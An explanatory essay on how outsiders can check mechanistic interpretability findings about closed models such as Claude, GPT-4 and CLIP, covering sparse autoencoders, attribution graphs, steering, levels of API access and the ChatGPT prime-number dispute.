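# Reproducing interpretability results on large models whose weights and training data are not released

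## What interpretability researchers publish and what developers withhold

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. These steps normally require a copy of the network. Yet many of the field's best-known findings concern closed models, which outsiders can use only through a chat window or a programming interface (API) because the developer keeps the weights and training data private. Anthropic has published findings of this kind about its Claude models, and OpenAI has about GPT-4. Readers who doubt a finding can't download the model to check it, so how much they can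 verify depends on exactly what the researchers claimed and which of the model's numbers the developer releases.

### A small example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorized the answer to a sentence like this one during training. Either process would produce "Austin", so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computations to tell which it used.

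A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights are numbers set during training, and the model uses the same ones for every prompt. The activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so the Dallas prompt and a soup recipe produce different activations. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Both read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, with one activation per token.

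A single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows one in an image classifier that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. The common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations (particular combinations of values) that they claim each stand for one concept. For example, Lindsey and colleagues claim that a group of related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they put together by hand and labelled "Texas", stands for that concept.

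### How the main tools work

The simplest way to label a feature is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the feature is most active, called dataset examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and found a feature whose strongest activations nearly all fall on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of its weaker activations fall on other monuments and tourist sights, so a label based only on the strongest activations may not describe the weaker ones.

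Feature visualisation makes an example instead of searching for one: an optimiser starts from a noise image and follows derivatives until the chosen neuron or feature activates strongly. This can separate what drives a neuron from what merely tends to accompany it in real pictures. (Lindsey and colleagues use the same phrase for a panel of text examples, which is a different thing.)

Someone has to find the features before labelling them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long learned list:

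$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the directions $d_i$ together with the encoder vectors $e_i$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_i$, so as to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

A sparse autoencoder's loss has one term that penalises poor reconstruction and another that penalises heavy use of features, with $\lambda$ setting the trade-off. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were dead, meaning they never activated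 on a sample of ten million tokens.

A sparse autoencoder describes one snapshot of the computation, and says nothing about how "Dallas" leads to "Texas". For this Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in detail. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help to imitate the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

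$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the matrices $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ come from training. Substituting these imitations for the real MLPs gives a "replacement model" made of features. It is a rough copy: on a small 18-layer test model, the best version picked the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. When studying a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the imitation missed as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple product, the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the researchers can draw the largest of these influences as an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt the graph contained the two-step path through Texas, and a shortcut alongside it.

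The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding or suppressing a feature while the original model runs and seeing how the output changes. A similar method, ablation, removes part of the model or its input to find out what depended on it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

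The swap is the most convincing evidence here because it predicted a specific wrong answer. Some of the other agreement is weaker evidence because the experimenters clamp activations up to a chosen layer, and below that layer some effects are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose true workings are known, these transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step links and still match the behaviour. If the same thing happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shortcut in the Dallas graph is more suspect than the path through Texas. The Dallas example was also hand-picked, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

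### What each level of access allows

Finding dataset examples requires only activations, since anyone with a large enough record of them could pick out the top passages without the weights. Training a sparse autoencoder or a cross-layer transcoder also requires only activations, though the transcoder needs them from every layer. Feature visualisation and attribution graphs need derivatives taken through the network, which in practice means having the weights. Steering and internal ablation require a way to change activations during a run, which a host can offer remotely while keeping the weights. Input ablation is the only one of these tools that works with outputs alone, so anyone can delete "the state containing" from the Dallas prompt and see what the model returns.

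| Level | Example | What it adds for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | ChatGPT in a browser | Answers to chosen prompts |
| API text | Claude through Anthropic's API | Some control over how the model picks tokens |
| Log-probabilities | An open-weight model on Hugging Face's hosting service; some closed-model APIs | The model's confidence in possible next tokens |
| Activations | Open-weight models on the National Deep Inference Fabric | Dataset examples, sparse autoencoders, steering where the host allows it |
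| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Every tool above, on a version that stays fixed |
| Training data and code | Olmo 3 | Tracing a behaviour back to what the model learned from |

At both text levels, chat and API, users cannot be sure what besides the model shapes the output. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a chat window gives access to a whole product, which can include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations, so "Austin" might come from a search result. An API may remove some of these, but the user cannot confirm which remain. Michaelov and colleagues also found no provider whose API gives fully deterministic output.

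A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token. It would show whether "Austin" was much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly. APIs that return log-probabilities usually do so for only the top few tokens, and the cutoff varies by provider. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method affected by this limit, which detects what extra training did to a model by comparing the tokens that rank highest before and after the training. If each list holds five tokens and the two lists barely overlap, there is little to compare. The cutoff also hides the probability of "Sacramento" after the Dallas prompt if that token isn't among those returned. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that lets the user choose which token's probability to see. Which closed models return any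 log-probabilities changes from release to release, so anyone trying to reproduce a result should check the provider's current documentation and record the date.

Public access to closed models ends there. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that gives its users internal states, and any further access is by special arrangement between the company and outsiders it chooses. The activations row therefore covers open-weight models, whose weights, tokenizer and running code anyone can download. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service in the United States, runs these models for people who lack the hardware and lets them read the internal states.

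Writers on AI safety testing often use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (outputs only), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain). It counts both log-probabilities and hidden activations as grey-box, although the two are very different for interpretability because researchers cannot train a sparse autoencoder on a handful of log-probabilities.

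Access to the weights still leaves some questions open. Whether the model memorised the Dallas sentence depends partly on its training text, and researchers can search that text when a model is fully open. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a current example of a fully open model. The software developer Simon Willison notes that its release includes the full training data, the training process and intermediate checkpoints.

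### What comes out, and why the rest stays in

Developers publish a good deal of their interpretability work even when they withhold the model. Ameisen and colleagues shared advice on building transcoders, details of their graph pruning, and the code for their graph viewer. Lindsey and colleagues put interactive graphs online, with text examples drawn from open datasets. OpenAI released code and a viewer for features from GPT-4 in June 2024. According to the viewer's note, as copied by Willison, the viewer covered 65,536 features and showed them on The Pile, a public text collection, instead of the company's own training data. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of 16 million features.

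Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that this is why they left out the model's size, removed the units from certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. Safety is a reason to guard weights, because someone who has them can train the safeguards away. It's harder to see what harm the units on a plot could do, so competition is presumably the main reason for leaving them out.

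Charnock and colleagues, outside researchers who favour wider access, say deeper access risks theft of weights, misuse by evaluators, and leaks of design secrets. Even log-probabilities carry some risk, since earlier research used them to work out a model's internal dimensions. Charnock and colleagues think contracts and technical safeguards can probably contain these risks. Legal exposure is harder to document from company statements. OpenAI's viewer used an "uncopyrighted" version of The Pile, without the Books3 collection and several other parts, which suggests that copyright was a consideration, but the note gives no reason.

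### Three kinds of repetition

People use "replication" to mean several things, and the differences matter a lot for closed models. Reproduction means repeating an analysis on the same model with the original materials. Direct replication means testing the same claim on the same model with new inputs or new code. Stand-in replication means testing the claim on a different, open model because researchers can't access the original.

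Reproducing the Dallas finding would require running Claude 3.5 Haiku with Anthropic's transcoder and computing the graph again. Only people with access from Anthropic can do this, because the weights are not released. Outsiders can still usefully examine the published graph and dispute its labels, but they have to trust the numbers behind it.

Researchers can still directly replicate claims about outputs. While Anthropic serves Claude 3.5 Haiku, anyone can check that it completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" and the Oakland prompt with "Sacramento", then try fifty obscure towns. A long run of right answers would make pure memorisation less plausible, but it wouldn't locate a Texas step inside the model or test what happens when somebody suppresses that step. Michaelov and colleagues conclude more generally that researchers can use a closed model to prove that a behaviour exists, but that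 it is not sufficient for work on mechanisms. Developers also retire old models, after which even the behavioural check is impossible.

Researchers without access to a model's weights therefore have to study internal mechanisms in other models, and the tools for doing so are public. *circuit-tracer* is an open software package that computes attribution graphs and runs interventions on any model that already has trained transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a joint write-up by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others, who call their results "replications and extensions" of the circuit-tracing work. The Dallas prompt has become a standard test case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses it on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features.

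*ADAG* (2026) asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, a version of the question, then groups the model's internal components into clusters and steers each one. Steering a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Steering one labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at only 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" making up much of the rest. Steering many of the other clusters hardly changed the output. These results look a lot like those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where suppressing the features for saying a capital also produced answers that weren't capitals. How much we can infer from the resemblance depends on how similar the two models are internally, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure directly.

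## Which parts of a finding outsiders can check

A finding about the inside of a model usually combines several claims, and each can need a different kind of access. The first step in checking a finding is to list its claims and work out what someone would have to see or change in the model to test each one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good example, partly because Anthropic once let the public test part of the finding. People who mention this feature may mean that it exists, that it is specific to the bridge, that it responds to pictures as well as text, that turning it up changes what Claude writes, or that other models have one too.

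### The Golden Gate Bridge feature, claim by claim

Outsiders can't test whether a feature exists, in either of two senses, because both tests need Claude's activations. In the narrow sense, the Golden Gate Bridge feature exists if entry 31,164,353 in the largest of Anthropic's three autoencoders is most active on mentions of the bridge. Most readers care about a stronger claim, that Claude itself uses that direction to represent the bridge and would do so if nobody had ever trained an autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues give some reason to distinguish the two. Their smallest autoencoder, with about a million features, has one for monuments and popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge along with the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. It also has a single "San Francisco" feature, which splits into two features in the middle-sized autoencoder and eleven narrower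 ones in the largest. Whether Claude "has" a feature for some landmark therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers train the autoencoder to find.

Specificity means that when the feature is active, the text really is about the bridge. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which means that when the text is about the bridge, the feature is active. If $C$ stands for "the text concerns the bridge", $f$ for the feature's activation and $t$ for a chosen threshold, then

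$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid f > t), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(f > t \mid C).$$

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues took roughly 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the feature's label fit each text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations got high grades and weaker ones got lower grades. Sensitivity was harder to measure because texts about a concept are difficult to collect without bias. As a basic check, the researchers used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages and found that this feature had the highest average activation of all features.

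How specific the feature looks depends heavily on the activation threshold. An outside reader objects in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. This can be true even if the strong activations all deserve their high grades, because weak activations may far outnumber them. Templeton and colleagues think very weak activations probably mean little, and point out that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They don't know why the weak ones are less specific. Low values might reflect uncertainty in Claude, or the autoencoder might have separated the concepts badly.

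A reader of the published report raised the objection, so outsiders can partly criticize the claim of specificity. The text examples come from The Pile and Common Crawl, which are public. Anthropic published random samples from across the activation range as well as the strongest cases, and anyone can grade these again with a different rubric. Outsiders can't run the feature on new text, such as a page about another suspension bridge.

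Templeton and colleagues confirm that they trained the autoencoder on text alone, yet one direction it found also responds to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that Claude's middle layer represents text about the bridge and pictures of it in a similar way. Claude accepts images, and had presumably learned to relate them to words before the researchers trained the autoencoder. The evidence is weaker than it is for text. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the results don't show how often the feature responds to other bridges. A sceptic would also want pictures with no writing in them, since typographic attacks on CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, show that a model can respond to a written word as if it were the object. Outsiders can show Claude a photograph and ask what it depicts, but Claude could answer correctly whether or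 not pictures and text share a feature.

Work on open vision-language models offers some hints about how Claude might process images and text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report visual features that support associations between images and text, and they checked their results by steering. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), researchers swapped parts of a model's computation between the image and text versions of a task. Performance held up when they swapped the parts that handle the question and generate the answer, but got worse when they swapped the parts that handle the image or passage itself. If Claude is similar, it could have a shared representation in the middle and a good deal of separate processing for images and text before that.

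The steering claim is about cause and effect. During a run, the researchers split the activations at the middle layer into the part that the autoencoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. They fix the bridge feature at some value $c$ and leave the missed part alone. In the notation of the previous section, this replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

at every token, which is a push along one direction. With $c$ at ten times the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

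A value that large deserves some suspicion. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features are normally active together and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model's output typically becomes incoherent, and it may repeat one token forever. So the experiment shows that this direction can steer Claude towards the bridge, but it is less informative about what the feature does at ordinary strength. It also doesn't show that an autoencoder is the only way to find such a direction. In two of seven other cases the researchers tested, cruder directions computed from a few example prompts steered about as well as the features.

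Templeton and colleagues studied only Claude 3 Sonnet, so their work doesn't show that other models have a Golden Gate Bridge feature, though readers may assume it. Outsiders can test this themselves by training an autoencoder on an open-weight model or searching existing ones on Neuronpedia, but the results will apply only to those models, not to Claude. A failed search would be weak evidence even about the model searched, because an autoencoder can miss concepts that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder.

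| Claim | Access needed | What outsiders could ever test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | Claude's activations and the autoencoder | Whether the published examples fit the label |
| It is specific to the bridge | Activations on a broad sample of text | The grades, on published examples only |
| It responds to images | Activations on images | Whether Claude recognises the bridge in a picture, which is a weaker claim |
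| Steering it changes behaviour | A way to alter activations during a run | The behaviour of one steered version, for 24 hours in May 2024 |
| Other models have one | Activations of those models | All of it, on open-weight models |

### The public demonstration

Within days of publishing the paper, Anthropic put a steered version of the model on its website, where anyone could click a bridge logo and talk to it. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge. When Willison asked it for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, the ingredients included Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and the instructions included letting the fog roll in.

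For about a day, anyone could directly replicate the behavioural part of the steering claim with their own prompts and compare the answers with those of ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in production at the time.

Users of Golden Gate Claude couldn't see how Anthropic had made the model fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic wrote that it had changed the model's activations directly, rather than telling Claude to play a part through a system prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on extra data). Users couldn't confirm this by chatting with the model, but they could have collected some evidence by telling ordinary Claude to mention the bridge in every answer and comparing the results. If ordinary Claude wrote a sensible recipe with a few jokes about the bridge, while the steered model listed bricks as an ingredient, that would favour Anthropic's account over a hidden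 system prompt, but it would do little to rule out fine-tuning.

The demonstration also didn't let users run the checks a researcher would want, such as turning the feature down, or turning up an unrelated one to see whether any strong amplification produces some kind of obsession. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how strongly it had amplified the feature, so it isn't clear how closely the demonstration matched the experiment in the paper.

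The chats confirm only that the model behaved as Anthropic described. Outsiders can still trust the report on other grounds, because there is little reason to think that Anthropic misdescribed what it did, and steering of this general kind works on open models, where people can inspect every step.

### Eyes in prose, code and ASCII art

Outsiders can check different parts of a later set of results from Anthropic. In *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied pictures made of text, using ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into an image, and SVG, a format in which code describes the shapes to draw. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a feature that is active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that serve as eyes in SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages. They had removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings, so no label identified the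 shapes. They report similar features in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Prose, SVG code and ASCII art all reach the model as text. Tarng and colleagues' claim that these features are cross-modal is therefore weaker in that respect than the claim about photographs of the bridge.

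The researchers strengthened the evidence by varying the drawings to see what the feature depends on. An "@" sign activates the eye feature only when it comes after the outline of a head in the preceding lines. In SVG, a circle activates it only after a larger circle for the face. In one test image, a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. In another dog, once they had moved the mouth and tail lines away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to a red collar. Such mistakes suggest that the features track the model's guess about what each shape depicts, and don't just react to familiar code.

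In the steering test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face with a slightly lower smile. When they steered against a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown, and at about half that strength it drew a straight mouth. Steering toward a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. The result is more convincing because the researchers had found these features by looking at ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, not by selecting them for their effect on drawings.

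Anthropic offered no public demonstration this time. The steering experiment used the base model of Sonnet 4.5, whereas customers talk to a version further trained as a chat assistant. But the post includes the full steering prompt, and every input is plain text, so a replication doesn't need a model that can process images. Someone with an open-weight language model could find a "smile" feature in the same way, run the same prompt, and see whether the face frowns.

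### What an API test can show

A claim about a feature often implies something about the model's behaviour that outsiders can test through an API. To check whether context determines if Claude treats a circle as an eye, someone could send SVG code that stops straight after a small black circle and ask what the circle probably depicts, once with a large yellow circle before the black one and once without. The code has to stop there because a language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the black circle can't depend on anything later in the file.

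If Claude answered "an eye" only when the large circle came first, the result would be consistent with what Tarng and colleagues found. It would be equally consistent with Claude having separate eye features for code and prose, or no eye feature at all. The opposite result would count against their finding but wouldn't refute it, since the wording of the question might have suggested a face. Deleting other parts of the input, or comparing log-odds where the API returns enough information, can make a test like this more precise, but it would still provide the same kind of evidence.

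Michaelov and colleagues group the difficulties with such tests under three headings. One is versioning, since a model's name may not refer to one fixed model. They counted three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default could change at each release. Developers can identify the exact model they studied, as Templeton and colleagues did by specifying the 3.0 version of Claude 3 Sonnet released on 4 March 2024. Users still have to trust the provider that the model behind a name stays the same. Even if it does, differences in hardware, software or numerical precision can alter the output, and providers rarely disclose these.

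The credit assignment problem is that a product's behaviour may not come from the language model inside it. For example, the answer "Austin" may come from a web search. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the product as a whole, but then they have to give up explaining why it behaves as it does.

Text output leaves out most of what the model computed, including the probabilities of words it didn't choose (the information restriction problem). A researcher might need those probabilities to test whether a model's predictions are consistent with the physical world, for example by checking that it assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as stuffing for a makeshift pillow. Asking the model to state the probabilities doesn't help, because the ones it writes may not match the ones it computed.

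Michaelov and colleagues then set out which research goals each kind of model can serve:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
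| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if someone deals with all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, though it may also need training data or code |

The "only in principle" entries are stricter than common practice, since researchers routinely evaluate closed models. Michaelov and colleagues argue that each result applies reliably only to the particular runs that produced it, so it is a poor guide to what the same product will do next month. They don't claim that these evaluations are worthless. Their argument may be too pessimistic about a large effect that appears in every version tested, but it is a fair warning about small differences between models and about any explanation of why models differ.

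### The dispute over prime numbers

Michaelov and colleagues illustrate how much a model's version can matter with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose accuracy at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The example is still instructive, mainly because of the argument that followed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed this and also tested 500 composite numbers. They reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed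 "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction.

On a test made only of primes, a model can score 100% by always guessing "prime" or zero by always guessing "composite", without testing any number for primality. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 would list the possible factors to check and then not check them, and they judged all four models equally bad at the task. They also distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do given the right prompt, from its behaviour on a particular prompt. According to the account of their argument in *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, later fine-tuning can change the behaviour without changing the capability.

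In *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4 seems to have gone from well above chance to roughly chance on this test. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when asked. The drop is 33 percentage points, so the 60% figure that Michaelov and colleagues give must come from a different comparison.

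Both sides agreed that the models' behaviour had changed. Outsiders could establish this through an API, but not why it had happened. Zou told Fortune (2023) that ChatGPT had stopped showing its steps "for reasons that are not clear". OpenAI might have retrained the model or altered something around it, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

Someone checking an interpretability claim can easily repeat the mistake in the original test. If they test a supposed eye detector only on drawings with eyes, they can't tell whether it detects eyes or responds to every drawing. A good test set includes cases where the claim predicts no response, such as drawings without eyes.

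### Existence proofs

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough for an existence proof, and this holds for behaviour that anyone can observe. A single valid mathematical proof from a system shows that a system can produce one, even if the developer later changes it, so versioning hardly matters. It also matters little which component was responsible, provided that the claim is about the whole system and not the language model alone. Michaelov and colleagues suggest using such results as a rough upper baseline for open models, or as evidence that a deployed product can cause a particular harm.

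Anthropic's claim that Claude 3 Sonnet contains a Golden Gate Bridge feature is an existence claim, but the verdict doesn't cover it because the researchers who observed the feature weren't working with a closed model. They had the weights, the activations and the autoencoder, so for them Claude was at least as open as any model that the public can download. Everyone else has only their report of what they saw. The table's last row is consistent with this, since it rules out closed models for work on mechanisms, but someone who read only the first row could easily misapply it.

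It helps to ask who made an observation and what they saw. Willison's transcript is good evidence that a system run by Anthropic wrote a recipe with bricks in it, but he didn't see feature 31,164,353. Transcripts from another hundred people would have strengthened the evidence for the behaviour but added little to the evidence about its cause.

Outsiders can't confirm a finding about a model's internals by asking the model. If a user asks Claude whether it has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude might only repeat claims about the research from its training data. A model's description of its internals may not match them, just as the probabilities it states may not match the ones it computes.

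### After a model's retirement

Neither version of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number study is still available, and Michaelov and colleagues describe research on such models as expiring along with them. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can gather new evidence for or against a finding about it, though the finding may still be true. Narayanan and Kapoor could test composite numbers because all four models were still available. A critic who thought of that test today could not use it to check the GPT-3.5 half of the result.

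For a finding about a model's internals, only the published examples and old transcripts remain. The feature doesn't carry over to the next model, because its number is a position in the list of features that Anthropic's autoencoder learned from one layer of one model. A successor needs a new autoencoder with its own list. Researchers may well find a bridge feature there too, but that would be a new finding about a different model.

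Developers could reduce the damage by promising to keep old versions running. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues asked for a way to specify an exact version, a commitment to keep it accessible for a reasonable period, and some assurance that both conditions hold. They knew of no provider that offered all three.

A promise to store old weights would be weaker than a promise of access to them, but still worth having. The developer, or someone it invites in, could rerun an experiment years later if it had also kept the autoencoder and the code. The public would have nothing new to test, so anyone relying on a developer's promise should check whether it covers access or only storage.

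Open-weight models are safer in this respect, but their hosts can still update or remove them. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if they can.

### The case for studying the largest models

Developers say they do interpretability research on closed models because some things appear only in large, capable models, and the most capable ones may be closed. Anthropic describes the features from an earlier single-layer toy model as "rather superficial". They did things like predicting biology nouns after the word "the" in a biology text. It describes the features from Claude 3 Sonnet as having a depth and abstraction that reflect that model's greater abilities.

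The code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When they turned it up on correct code, Claude produced a false error message. When they turned it down far enough on faulty code, Claude gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A one-layer model is unlikely to contain anything like this. Critics had also doubted that sparse autoencoders would work on production models, and researchers could only test that on a large model.

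The argument is sound, but it compares Claude with a one-layer toy model and leaves out all the models in between, so it shows that some features need more than a toy model without showing that they need Claude. The eye features are evidence against the stronger claim, since Tarng and colleagues found them in Claude 3.5 Haiku as well as in the more advanced Sonnet 4.5. A failure to find a feature in a smaller model could also reflect the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder would need around a billion active features before it had one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and few outside groups could afford to train one that large.

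Michaelov and colleagues argue that the comparisons used to claim that only closed models have the best abilities are unreliable, so reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model. This argument is more convincing for an outsider choosing a model to study than for Anthropic, which can examine Claude directly and has good reasons to understand the model it sells. If a phenomenon appears only in the largest closed models, the developer is right to study it there, and outsiders will have no smaller open model in which to look for it.

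## CLIP's multimodal neurons and the materials released with them

OpenAI released its image-and-text model CLIP in stages, which lets researchers see what each kind of material adds. It announced CLIP on 5 January 2021 and let people download small versions. On 4 March it published a study of the neurons in a larger version, along with that version's weights. It has never released the training data.

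### Neurons that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a word

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions, and each turns its input into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. According to Fortune (2021), CLIP learned from 400 million images from the internet. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label and compares the captions with the picture. If $u$ is the picture's vector and $v_j$ the vector of the caption for label $j$, the probability of that label is

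$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(100\cos(u, v_j))}{\sum_k \exp(100\cos(u, v_k))}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the caption that points in the most similar direction wins.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, mostly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". The researchers compare it to a human neuron found in 2005 that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

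"Text" here means a picture with writing in it, because these neurons are in the image network, which doesn't take captions as input. The finding therefore differs from the claim about Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is active on both photographs and ordinary text tokens.

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons to estimate how many make sense to a person. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that were each recognisable, and 6% made no sense to them. The 76% includes every neuron that somebody could label, whether or not it responds to photographs, drawings and words alike.

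The most thorough tests concern a neuron for Donald Trump. The researchers divided its range, from strongest inhibition to strongest activation, into equal intervals, collected about 650 images spread across them, and sorted the images into categories by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. In a second test, they searched Google Images for various people "giving a speech at a microphone", to keep the setting roughly constant, and compared each person's median activation. Trump had the highest, while colleagues such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon also activated the neuron, but more weakly.

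Goh and colleagues say in their general description of the method that the labeller couldn't see how strongly each image had activated the neuron. But they also say they were surprised, while labelling the Trump images, that pictures about black and gay rights consistently gave strong negative activations. A labeller who couldn't see the activations shouldn't have noticed this, so the blinding may have been looser for this neuron. Goh and colleagues followed this up properly by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights" and taking the top ten images for each without looking at the activations. Those images reliably had activations around three to six standard deviations below zero. One co-author, Nick Cammarata, labelled all the images for plots of this kind, more than 1,500 in total, so an obvious check would be to have someone else relabel them.

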